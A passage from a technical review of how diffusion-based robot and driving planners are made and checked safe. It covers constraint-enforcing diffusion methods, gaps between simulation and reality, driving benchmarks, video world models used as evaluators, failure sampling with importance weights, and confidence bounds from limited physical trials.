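| SafeDiffuser, basic | 100% | 4% | 1.19 | 149 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 100% | 52% | 0.91 | 487 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 100% | 4% | 1.22 | 129 |
| DiRecT | 100% | 97% | 1.50 | 18 |

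Six methods produced only safe plans, but their share of safe runs ranged from 4% to 97%. Giaretta and colleagues explain that the earlier methods satisfied the constraints by moving far from the training data, and some of their plans went through the maze walls. These plans could still count as safe because the safety check covered only the added obstacles. The model had learned about the walls from its data, but the correction overrode that learning. The primal-dual plans were also about 10,000 times rougher than DiRecT's, as measured by how abruptly the velocity changes.

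The constraints in this test included linear equations of motion, which Giaretta and colleagues had fitted to about four million recorded transitions. Small errors in each step added up over a plan of 384 steps. A plan can therefore obey its dynamics model exactly and still be impossible to follow closely.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which Giaretta and colleagues had to adapt to these extra equations. They report that this made the primal-dual methods and some versions of SafeDiffuser unstable. They also used a general-purpose solver. The fast formula of Xiao and colleagues would cut the time for 256 passes from 149 seconds to about 1.8, but it doesn't handle the added equations. The gap between safe plans and safe runs is better supported than the ranking of the methods, because it appears within each method.

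DiRecT was slower in the narrow version of the maze, at 98 seconds per plan, and 94% of its runs were safe. It did best on a simulated arm that had to pass six pillars and some added barriers, with a new plan made after every few steps. All 100 runs were safe and reached the target, and each plan took 0.69 seconds, compared with 0.22 without constraints. On the same task, 77% of runs were safe with projection and 37% with SafeDiffuser's basic version. Guidance, the weakest method in theory, had 88% safe runs and reached the target in 98%, but took 6.6 seconds per plan.

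Enforcing a simpler constraint barely reduced task performance. In a block-pushing task with a speed limit, 65% of samples from an ordinary diffusion policy obeyed the limit, and its task score was 0.928. With DiRecT, every sample obeyed the limit, and the score was 0.924 or 0.913, depending on an added penalty that kept two paths apart.

### Correcting the simulated drive

Ku and Lyu (2026), in *PC-Diffuser*, identify a different fault in SafeDiffuser and similar methods. The barrier condition holds across denoising passes rather than over driving time, so it certifies nothing about the car's motion. Ku and Lyu want to certify the motion that results when a controller follows the plan.

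In each pass, PC-Diffuser simulates a car following the predicted clean path, using a simple model of steering and speed. If the car would come too close to another vehicle, the software slows the car but keeps the steering, for the same reason that PACS brakes along the planned path. It then adds noise to the corrected path and returns it to the diffusion model for the next pass. The barrier function measures the distance between the lengthwise centre lines of the two cars, which is less cautious in narrow lanes than drawing a circle around each car.

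Ku and Lyu tested this on nuPlan, a driving benchmark built from about 1,300 hours of recorded traffic in four cities. They took one of its test sets and kept only the 68 scenarios in which the original diffusion planner had crashed. PC-Diffuser crashed in seven of them (10.29%), guidance in 74%, and the three versions of SafeDiffuser in 79% to 89%. PC-Diffuser's driving score, which also counts progress and comfort, was 0.59 out of 1, and no other method scored above 0.15.

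The original planner's crash rate is 100% because of how Ku and Lyu chose the scenarios, and almost any change to the planner would lower it. The set also can't show new crashes in scenarios that the original planner handled well. The full test sets are better evidence on new crashes. The driving score, which an at-fault collision can reduce to zero, rose from 0.83 to 0.88 on the set that supplied the 68 scenarios and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a set of hard cases.

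PC-Diffuser's collision rate rose to 21% without the simulated car, and to 17% when the software corrected only the finished plan instead of every pass. But correcting every pass made planning five times slower than the original, compared with 1.5 times for a single correction. At the resulting rate of two plans per second, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels about 7 metres between plans.

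Ku and Lyu prove that a speed satisfying the barrier condition always exists, because the car can stop. However, their formula for how fast the gap changes includes only the planning car's own motion. When that car stands still, the formula gives zero even if another car is driving towards it. The proof also allows the speed to drop to zero in one time step. If a step lasts a tenth of a second, stopping from 50 kilometres per hour would take a deceleration of about 14 times gravity. The theorem therefore holds for a car that can stop within one time step among stationary obstacles, and the evidence for PC-Diffuser in traffic comes from simulation.

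### Gaps in time and moving obstacles

*Safe Model Predictive Diffusion with Shielding* (Kim, Majd and colleagues, 2025) provides a safety guarantee that accounts for the vehicle's dynamics. The planner uses no learned network. It denoises towards low-cost plans by simulating many candidate control sequences with a known dynamics model. For each candidate, it checks after every control input that a fallback could still bring the vehicle to a state where it can remain safe, and switches to the fallback if it couldn't. This applies the induction argument of Black-Box Simplex inside the planner. The software checks the final plan again because an average of safe plans may be unsafe.

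Kim and colleagues' theorem covers the vehicle's states at all future time steps if the dynamics model is exact. They assume that the vehicle stays safe while moving from one safe state to the next. This assumption matters more when the waypoints are farther apart. If two neighbouring waypoints lie on the edge of the 0.5-metre post and are 0.2 metres apart, the straight line between them cuts about 1 centimetre into the post. Enlarging the post by that amount in the planner would solve the problem. If trapped waypoints are one metre apart, the line goes through the post's centre, and a small margin doesn't help.

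Like the proofs and filters, these constraints depend on correct obstacle positions, which are harder to supply when the obstacles move. In another test by Zhang and colleagues, a simulated ball had to avoid a second, moving ball, and the planner knew only the second ball's current position. The unconstrained model broke the safety constraint 38% of the time, projection 26% and SafeDiffuser 22%. The primal-dual and augmented Lagrangian methods broke it about 2% of the time, with a new plan after every action.

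PC-Diffuser relies on the diffusion model's forecast of where the other cars will go, so a wrong forecast puts the barrier in the wrong place. Ku and Lyu attribute the remaining collisions to the benchmark's simulated drivers, who sometimes close in on the car from all sides in a way that real drivers would not. They acknowledge that PC-Diffuser has limited ability to anticipate how human drivers will react, and leave tests with more realistic traffic to future work.

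## Testing proposals in simulation

If Ku and Lyu are right that unrealistic simulated drivers caused PC-Diffuser's remaining crashes, those crashes are false alarms, meaning failures that would not happen on a road. A simulator can also give false confidence by leaving out conditions that would make the system fail. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) use both terms in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a survey of 235 studies. False confidence is the more dangerous error because it can put an unsafe system on the road, whereas false alarms waste engineers' time.

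Lambertenghi and colleagues divide a driving test into six parts: the road and weather, the other road users, the sensors, the estimate of the car's position, the steering and brakes, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each part can be real or simulated, so a "simulated" test might involve a real car braking for a virtual pedestrian. Only 61 of the studies reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. A study that measures only the realism of camera images can't show whether more realistic images make the test results more accurate.

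### Scoring a plan against a recording

The easiest test to run compares a proposed path with the path a human driver took in the same recorded scene and measures the average distance between them. The car never carries out the plan, so the test is open loop. *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), KE:SAI's research post about an openly released driving model, explains how this can hide a common fault, braking too late when the car ahead slows down. Most recorded driving is uneventful, so a model can match the human driver most of the time by keeping its present speed. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case in which a small network matched the best planners on one such test, although its only inputs were the car's own speed and acceleration.

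NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded traffic, scores safety and progress instead of similarity. Its software moves the car along the proposed path for four seconds while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, then computes

NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 2·C + 5·EP) / 12

NC is the score for not causing a collision, DAC for staying on the drivable surface, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress along the route. NC and DAC multiply the rest of the score, so a plan that causes a crash can score zero however comfortable it is.

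When recorded traffic is replayed in simulation, the other road users cannot react to the car. Gasgoo's *Is the World Model the Next Big Test* (2026), a trade-press report on Baidu's driverless taxis, gives the example of a car that changes lanes a second earlier after a software update. On a real road, the surrounding drivers would adjust, but in the replay they continue as before and may run into the car. This matters most for novel proposals. Recorded traffic is a reasonable guide to what would have happened if a plan is close to what the human driver did, but it becomes less useful the further the plan departs from the recording.

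### Closed-loop driving tests

In a closed-loop test, the car carries out the start of its plan, the simulator computes the new situation, and the planner plans again. Small errors can then build up, and other drivers can respond to the car. Bench2Drive runs closed-loop tests on 220 short routes in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. It also converts each path into steering, throttle and brake commands, a step that NAVSIM leaves out.

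HUGSIM, another closed-loop test, rebuilds recorded streets in 3D (*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, 2026), so it can show the planner views from positions the recording car never reached. *PlanWAM* (2026) ran a planner trained for NAVSIM in HUGSIM, without adapting it, to expose errors that build up over a longer drive.

Many reactive simulated drivers follow a formula for keeping their distance from the car ahead, but the formula doesn't cover a driver who is looking at a phone or misjudges a gap.

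Wang and colleagues collected published results to test whether open-loop scores predict closed-loop ones. One open-loop score, distance from the recorded path, did not. Across seven planners, they report a rank correlation of −0.36 between this distance and the Bench2Drive score, where −1 would mean that planners closer to the recorded path always scored higher. Ranking the seven published values gives an even weaker correlation of −0.14. The planner with the smallest distance had the second-worst closed-loop score.

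NAVSIM scores were much better predictors, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. The five that scored highest in NAVSIM were:

| Planner | NAVSIM score | No collision (NC) | Progress (EP) | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
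| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |

SafeDrive was the best of all eight at avoiding collisions in NAVSIM, but it had the lowest closed-loop score of these five. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Bench2Drive's penalties for driving too slowly, but their own data make this doubtful. VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt made less progress than SafeDrive in NAVSIM, yet scored higher in Bench2Drive. The version of Bench2Drive used for these scores also counts slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The cause of SafeDrive's low score is therefore unknown.

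The closed-loop score doesn't measure safety either. It multiplies the share of the route completed by 0.5 for each collision with a pedestrian and by 0.6 for each collision with a vehicle. A planner that finished every route but hit one pedestrian on each would score 50, more than the weakest of the eight planners did. Anyone using such a benchmark as safety evidence needs the collision counts as well as the score.

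*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) tested more simulated towns than earlier work and found that errors measured against recordings predicted closed-loop driving even less well than that work had suggested. Giving more weight to errors in uncertain situations raised the correlation with closed-loop driving by 13% in CARLA. According to KE:SAI, earlier fully open driving models either used a single benchmark or needed separately tuned weights for each one, so a high score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. The KE:SAI model used the same weights on six benchmarks.

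### From a simulated score to a real road

Those comparisons are all between simulations. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested two versions of a planner on a real road. Both had learned by imitation, and one was then trained further by reinforcement learning with the NAVSIM score as its reward, which raised that score from 0.861 to 0.904. A planner trained this way might improve its score without driving any better.

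On a full-size vehicle, the further-trained version went farther along a 144-metre route with a curve in all six pairs of drives, averaging 51.6 metres compared with 41.2 for the other version. If the versions were equally good, it would go farther in all six pairs by chance once in 64 experiments. However, the safety driver had to stop every drive in the first half of the curve. The simulated scores correctly predicted which version was better, but a score of 0.904 out of 1 did not mean that the car could get round the curve. Six pairs were also too few to establish the size of the improvement.

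### Errors in physics and images

A physics simulator computes motion from quantities such as mass, friction and suspension stiffness, and a simulated test can't reveal an error in any of them. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared simulated and real stunts such as the J-turn, in which a car reversing at speed spins round to face forwards. Peak sideways acceleration in the simulator was 3.5 to 11 times the real value, but peak roll was only about a tenth of the real value.

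The simulated car was also faster, reaching 12.8 metres per second compared with 5.6 for the real car. On the same curve, this difference alone would multiply the sideways acceleration by about five. Speed can't explain why the real car rolled more, because a slower car should roll less. Using this simulator to check for rollovers would give an engineer false confidence, and using it to check sideways acceleration might give false alarms. Even a simulation that copies one particular machine, such as the digital twin of NASA's Perseverance rover, has to be checked for each quantity that matters.

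Unrealistic images can also distort a test. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system in the real world, in an ordinary simulator and in a simulator with images reconstructed from real camera footage. The system failed the scenario in all three runs with ordinary rendering and completed it in all three with the reconstructed images. Without this comparison, an engineer might have tried to fix the driving system when the rendering had caused the failures.

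Simulating a household robot would require building a physical and visual model of every object it might touch. Cloth, liquids and people are especially hard to simulate, and making the images realistic enough can take months.

### Robot policies in video world models

A learned world model avoids this work by generating the sensor view directly. It takes the current camera images and the robot's planned movements and predicts the next camera images. The policy uses these images to propose its next action chunk, and the process repeats. No equation prevents objects in the images from passing through each other or disappearing.

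*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Google DeepMind, 2025) reports the largest comparison with real robots. Researchers adapted Veo, a video generator, to simulate a two-armed robot with four cameras. They tested eight versions of a vision-language-action policy on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar in a lunch bag, and ran more than 1,600 trials on real robots for comparison. Each generated episode lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded.

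The world model ranked the eight versions accurately, but it predicted success rates that were too low. A correlation does not detect this kind of error. If three policies succeed in 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials and a world model predicts 20%, 30% and 40%, the correlation is 1 and the ranking is correct. Such a model could help an engineer choose between two policies but not decide whether either is reliable enough to use.

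The researchers also changed the scenes by editing the first image. They added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle, then rebuilt the same scenes on real tables. For the best policy, the world model correctly predicted that the unfamiliar objects would hurt performance most and the toys least. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, although it rests on very few conditions. For each condition, the study also found the largest gap in real success rate between it and any other condition that the model had ranked in the wrong order relative to it. These gaps averaged six percentage points.

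The edited scenes also exposed hazards. When told to grab a red block quickly, the robot in the video touched a person's hand next to the block. When told to close a laptop, it closed it on a pair of scissors lying on the keyboard. Both happened again when the researchers recreated the scenes with real props. These examples show that a generated video can reveal a real hazard, but not how many hazards are missing from the videos or appear only in them. In one episode, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Contact with small objects was a general weakness in the videos.

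Other world models overestimate how often policies succeed. Both models tested in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) did so on three simple tasks. In *DreamTrue* (2026), one reason was that the baseline models often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. The line fitted to the baseline predictions gives a success rate of about 18% when the true rate is 10%, and 91% when the true rate is 90%. The predictions therefore inflate the success rates of weak policies most and understate the gap between weak and strong ones. Further training reduced the average error, measured against a physics simulator, from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports the same pattern and points to training data made up mainly of successful demonstrations as a cause.

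A few physical trials combined with many simulated ones could correct a world model's error if that error were constant. Correction is harder when the error depends on the policy.

Training on failures seems to help. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, a world model also trained on failures predicted the real success rates of six policies with a correlation of 0.983, using 90 sessions for each policy. This is the closest agreement in any of these studies, but the test was easier than the others in one respect. The world model received the first image and the policy's sequence of actions, so errors in the generated images could not affect what the policy did. *PlayWorld* (2026) did run its policies in a closed loop, in a world model trained on a robot's undirected play, and reached a correlation of 0.877.

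### Failures that world models miss

A world model can predict a policy's success rate correctly and still show the wrong failures. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models against the physics simulator RoboTwin, using five policies, 20 two-armed tasks and 50 runs of each combination. When they repeated the reference runs in RoboTwin, the policies' success rates had a correlation of 0.942 with the first set. The best world model reached a correlation of 0.597, and the other six ranged from −0.31 to 0.26.

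The correlation was close to zero for where in the task each policy failed. The best of the seven models reached 0.095, compared with 0.903 for repeated reference runs. In a task that required the robot to arrange blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of reference runs and while placing it in 16%. In a world model called DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. An engineer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve the placing, although the grasp was the main problem.

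Zhang and colleagues also looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success rate. In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut the success rate in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Four world models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. Across all models and 60 such pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the predictions understated the size of the change. The researchers had chosen pairs with large changes, which left more room to understate than to overstate. Even so, a validator who relied on these predictions to find the limits of a policy's safe operating range could easily set them too wide.

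These results are much worse than Google DeepMind's, perhaps partly because the models and robots differ. The calculations also differ. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within each task, whereas the Veo study combined five tasks into one success rate per policy, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Checking whether a particular proposal is safe is closer to comparing policies within one task.

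### Searching for likely failures

Even a perfect simulator won't reveal a failure if the tester never tries the conditions that cause it. Testers usually draw disturbances at random, with the frequencies expected in service, and run the simulation for each. When failures are rare, almost all of these runs show the system working normally.

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. A failure occurs when the first is above 3 or below −3 and the second is above 3. That happens about once in 274,000 draws, so 50,000 draws would probably find nothing. An optimiser would find a failure quickly, but it might keep finding failures with the first number on the same side of zero and never find those on the other side.

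They want samples from the whole distribution of failures. If x is a sequence of disturbances, p(x) its probability density in service and F the set of sequences that make the system fail, the target is

p(x | failure) ∝ 1[x ∈ F] · p(x)

The term 1[x ∈ F] equals one for a failure and zero otherwise, so likely disturbances remain more common than unlikely ones among the failures.

Their method, DiFS, trains a diffusion model to produce such sequences. It starts with 10,000 random sequences and simulates each one to measure its robustness, meaning how far the system stayed from failure. For most of the test problems, DiFS sets a threshold that half of the runs fall below. It trains the diffusion model with robustness as an input, then requests new sequences with robustness between the threshold and failure. After simulating these, it lowers the threshold, adds the results to its data and trains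 again on the runs closest to failure. The process ends when the threshold reaches the failure level.

Delecki and colleagues tested DiFS on five problems, using between 50,000 and 100,000 simulations for each. The largest problem involved an F-16's automatic system for avoiding the ground, with the aircraft starting at 600 feet and its nose 30 degrees down. The model had to generate errors in six sensor readings at each of 200 time steps, or 1,200 numbers. They report that DiFS represented the failures more accurately and found more kinds of failure than two older methods did.

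### The Stanford intersection study

Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended this method in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* so that one trained model could handle different starting positions and speeds. A simulated car had to cross an intersection while a second car approached from the north, south, east or west. The first car measured the other's position and speed with random errors, and the diffusion model generated sequences of errors that might cause a collision.

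For comparison, they ran ordinary random simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. When the second car came from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or one in about 688,000. The cross-entropy method (CEM), an older technique that fits a bell-shaped distribution to the runs nearest to failure, found no collisions there. The share of runs that ended in a collision was as follows:

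| Second car from | Random | CEM | Diffusion | Diffusion compared with random | Diffusion coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 0.000145% | 0% | 21.34% | 147,000 times | 0.80 |
| North | 0.0757% | 1.30% | 0.48% | 6 times | 0.90 |
| West | 0.00217% | 0.69% | 0.94% | 430 times | 0.43 |
| East | 0.00925% | 1.38% | 1.60% | 170 times | 0.78 |

Coverage measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variety in the random collisions the generated collisions reproduced. The diffusion model had better coverage than CEM wherever CEM found any collisions.

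The impressive result from the south isn't typical. The diffusion model found collisions from the north only six times as often as random sampling did, and took 90 hours to train. It also missed much of the variety in collisions from the west. Wang and colleagues could measure what it missed only because they already had over 1,000 collisions from random sampling for each direction. Testers of a real system with rarer failures wouldn't have that reference, so they wouldn't know what the generator had left out.

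In the simulation, the tested car followed a fixed path and could change only its acceleration. There was only one other car, and the researchers chose the sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures. The percentages therefore describe the search method and don't show how dangerous any real intersection is.

### Weighting the failures

A generator that makes 21% of runs fail has not shown that the car crashes 21% of the time. To recover the real probability, the tester has to give each failure a weight that corrects for how much more often the generator produces it. Let q(x) be the generator's probability density for a disturbance sequence x. The probability of failure under p can be rewritten as an average under q:

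P(failure) = ∫ 1[x ∈ F] p(x) dx = ∫ 1[x ∈ F] (p(x)/q(x)) q(x) dx

With N runs drawn from q, the estimate is therefore

P ≈ (1/N) Σ 1[xᵢ ∈ F] · wᵢ, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose 1,000 generated runs include 200 failures, and the average weight of those failures is 0.0001. The weights add up to 200 × 0.0001 = 0.02, and dividing by 1,000 gives an estimated failure rate of 0.00002, or one failure in 50,000 runs. Random sampling would need about ten million runs to find 200 failures. If all 200 weights are equal, the standard error is about 6% of the estimate.

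Unequal weights make the estimate much less reliable. Suppose one of the 200 failures has a weight of 0.01 and the other 199 have a combined weight of 0.01. That one run then accounts for half the estimate, and a repeat of the experiment without it would give a result half as large. A tester should therefore report the largest weights along with the total.

The formula also requires q(x) to be greater than zero for every failure that can occur under p. If half the real probability of failure comes from situations that the generator never produces, the estimate will settle at half the true value, and more runs won't correct it. Low coverage therefore makes the estimate too low, as well as leaving the list of failures incomplete. q(x) is also difficult to calculate for a diffusion model, because the model can reach the same output through many different sequences of noise. Wang and colleagues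 do not estimate a probability this way.

The weights depend on p, the assumed frequency of disturbances in service. If the sensor errors that cause collisions are ten times as common on a real road as assumed, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate.

### One model as planner and tester

The Stanford generator searched for sensor errors and needed no recorded driving. A generator that controls other cars usually learns from recorded traffic, as does the planner it tests. *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (Pal, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a single diffusion model as both planner and test generator. Trained on nuPlan's recorded traffic, the model generates future paths for all the cars in a scene. It plans by generating a path for its own car, and creates tests by generating one for a chosen neighbour, with guidance that pushes that car towards dangerous behaviour such as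 cutting in and then braking.

They tested two diffusion planners, DP and their own SSDS-DP, in 25 scenes where the other car cut in and braked:

| Planner | Score, ordinary traffic | Score, hard scenarios | At-fault collisions, ordinary | At-fault collisions, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DP | 80.49 | 67.29 | 4% | 23% |
| SSDS-DP | 84.65 | 53.96 | 4% | 26% |

SSDS-DP scored better than the other planner in ordinary traffic but worse in the hard scenarios, so a good benchmark score did not predict how well a planner would cope with them. The difference in collisions between the two planners is less than one scene. Pal and colleagues chose the scenes by hand, using criteria fixed beforehand, and acknowledge that this could have introduced bias. The dangerous car's speed and acceleration stayed fairly close to those of normal driving.

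The test exposed weaknesses in planners much like the generator, so the planners and generator can't have identical blind spots, but these could overlap considerably. The generator and both planners learned from nuPlan. If nobody in those recordings drives the wrong way down a road, the planners have no examples of how to respond, and the generator is unlikely to produce the situation. Guidance can push a car towards rarer behaviour, but it starts from what the generator has learned. The planner and the generator also share the network that interprets the scene. If that network misreads an unusual road layout, the planner may choose a bad path, and the generator may fail to build a test that reveals it.

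Neither planner tried to steer round the other car in the cut-in and braking tests, and braking alone could not prevent the collisions at intersections. The generator exposed this shared weakness, but it is unclear from the study which other weaknesses it missed, because every planner and every scenario came from the same data. Pal and colleagues call the planners independent, which is true of the software interface but not of the training. A better test would add a planner based on written rules and a generator trained on traffic data from elsewhere, then compare the failures that each generator finds. The same concern applies to world models if they and the policies learn from the same robots' recordings.

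### A standard for virtual test environments

ISO/PAS 34506:2026, *Qualification of virtual test environments*, is the first internationally agreed method for judging whether a driving simulator is good enough for safety evidence (ISO, 2026). ISO published it on 7 October as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS), which it can issue faster than a full International Standard. Highways News announced it on 5 November in *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. Siddartha Khastgir of the University of Warwick and Benoit Anctil of Transport Canada led the project.

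The document covers both open-loop and closed-loop testing. A developer has to give evidence that the virtual test environment is credible in how well it performs, how its makers developed it, and how testers use it. How testers use it matters because a simulator that predicts braking on a dry motorway may be useless for a J-turn.

According to ISO, the document does not cover assessing individual simulation models, such as those of a sensor or a vehicle's dynamics. Engineers would therefore need another method to validate the part of the stunt simulator that calculates roll. The document does not evaluate the driving system either, so a planner can fail badly in a fully qualified environment. Highways News adds that qualification can support an application for approval under a new United Nations regulation but does not replace the regulation's requirements.

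It is less clear how well the method suits learned simulators. Daniel Quirke of Wayve, a driving company that contributed to the document, told Highways News that he looks forward to the document developing to cover the latest simulation methods. This suggests that it does not fully cover them yet. A developer using a video world model would have to show at least that failed grasps stay failed and that objects don't appear from nowhere. The models in WorldFailBench would struggle to meet even a modest version of this requirement.

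## What a limited number of physical trials can show

Physical trials involve real friction, lighting and contact, so nobody has to model them. The drawback is the small number of trials. According to *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025), the usual number is 10 to 60 per setting, because someone has to reset the scene after each trial and large models run slowly.

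### Trials without a failure

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction p of its runs. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)^n. With 95% confidence, we can rule out every p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest p that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the approximation comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Gao and colleagues calculate that the upper limit on the failure rate is 13.9% after 20 trials without a failure and 5.8% after 50. If the true failure rate were above 5.8%, fewer than one in 20 series of 50 trials would have no failures.

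The filter that kept sweets from spilling in 60 attempts could therefore still let them spill in up to 4.9% of attempts. The sorting arm broke no safety rule in 30 filtered runs, which gives a limit of 9.5%, but a proof also supports its safety. For the two successful Mars drives that a generative model planned, the limit is 78%.

For a machine that runs continuously, we can count hours instead of runs. To show that it fails less than once per million hours, an engineer needs about three million hours without a failure. That would take one robot 342 years of running day and night, or 100 robots almost three and a half years. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours. A good machine can also miss this standard by chance, since even a robot that fails only once per ten million hours has a 26% chance of at least one failure in three million.

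### Road deaths

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, applied this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They worked out how far a fleet would have to drive to show three different things with 95% confidence:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
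|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failure occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance that the test detects the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before releasing a car. They consider even these distances optimistic, because the calculations assume that the human rate is known exactly. That rate keeps changing and had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994.

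Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the distance in the first cell of the table, which applies only if nobody dies. Waymo's summary groups deaths with serious injuries, and reports 95% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have over the same distance, which works out at about three instead of 58. This difference is statistically significant, but there are still too few miles to detect a 20% difference in deaths. Waymo also accumulated the mileage after release. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether a software version is ready, then uses the road data to check that process.

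### Conditions like those tested

The bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in service. In one experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a robot tried to fold a towel ten times from each of five starting arrangements. From fifty successes in such a test, we would learn a lot about those five arrangements but much less about all the ways a towel can lie on a table.

Trials whose outcomes depend on each other also provide less evidence than the same number of independent trials. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, has the robot do several jobs in a row without resetting the scene, so one job's outcome can affect the next. It recommends counting whole runs or correcting for the dependence. If 50 successful jobs come from five runs, and the jobs in each run always succeed or fail together, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate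 is 45% instead of 5.8%.

The tests may miss some conditions. Suppose 2% of the work is done on a wet floor, but all 50 trials were on a dry one. The robot might fail every time on the wet floor, so the overall failure rate could be as high as 2% + 98% × 5.8% = 7.7%. That is still below a target of 10%. But when the target is one failure per million hours, the untested conditions must make up less than a millionth of the operating time, or the engineer needs other evidence about them. Waymo's cities, for instance, get almost no snow, so its record provides no evidence about driving in snow.

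A generative model adds another source of variation, because it may propose something different each time. If it makes a dangerous proposal once in 1,000 runs, testing the proposals from 50 runs will miss the danger about 95% of the time. Repeating one novel proposal 50 times would test that proposal much better, but would show little about the model's other proposals.

### Blind trials at Toyota

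In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute investigated whether robots benefit from learning many tasks at once. The team trained large behaviour models, which are multitask diffusion policies, on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations and compared them with single-task policies trained from scratch. The comparison used 1,800 trials on real two-armed robots and more than 47,000 in simulation. Each combination of task, policy and condition had 50 real trials or, with a few exceptions, 200 simulated ones.

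The operator running each real trial did not know which policy was in control. Every policy had one attempt at each starting arrangement, in random order, so that a change in the lighting would not favour one of them. Between attempts, the operator restored the arrangement by matching the live camera image to a reference picture. Other staff rechecked about 27% of the recorded trials and disagreed with the original judgement of success or failure in 2.3% of those. An error rate of that size hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50% and 80%, but it would obscure a failure rate of one in 1,000.

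After further training on a single task, the large models generally outperformed the policies trained from scratch, and they needed only a third to a fifth as much data for that task to match those policies. With 50 trials per policy, however, the difference in success rate was significant on only two of five complex real tasks. It was significant on four when the team scored how many steps of the task the robot had completed.

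The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error after 50 trials is about ±14 percentage points. Gao and colleagues calculate that it takes about 356 trials per policy to reliably distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one.

The team made the tasks hard, aiming for success rates around 50%, where differences between policies are easiest to see. The results are therefore good evidence about which training method works better, but they don't show how often a robot would succeed in someone's kitchen. The study was also not designed to measure how often a robot would hurt someone.

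### After retraining

The Toyota team's margins of error apply to one trained network at a time. Training involves random choices, so repeating it on the same data would produce a different network with a different success rate. Repeating the real trials for many such networks would be very expensive.

Further training can also make a policy worse. On a simulated task that required turning a cup upside down, the large model succeeded in only 33.5% of runs after further training on the task, far less often than before. In 89 of 200 runs, the arm never left its starting position. Snyder and colleagues found a large improvement between two versions of a towel-folding policy from the same training run. The early version succeeded in 56% of 50 trials and the later one in 92%. An engineer therefore can't assume that a retrained policy will behave much like the old one, or count 50 trials of each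 version as 100 trials of a single policy.

The Toyota team faced this problem when it discovered, after the trials, that a programming error had scaled some of the training data incorrectly. Repeating the real trials would have cost too much, so the team tested a corrected model in simulation on a smaller set of tasks. The corrected model performed similarly to the original in ordinary conditions and better in altered ones, but the team did not run a comparable set of real trials on it.

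Some earlier evidence still applies after retraining. New network weights don't change the robot's braking distance or sensor delay, so those measurements remain valid unless the new policy moves the robot at speeds or with loads that nobody measured. Tests of a safety filter also remain useful if the filter works whatever the model proposes. The policy's own failure rate has to be estimated again, using only trials run after retraining.

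### Comparing two versions in fewer trials

After retraining, the engineer will usually want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. A conventional test fixes the number of trials in advance. If 20 trials per version are inconclusive, running ten more and testing again increases the chance of finding a "significant" difference by luck, and each further test increases it again.

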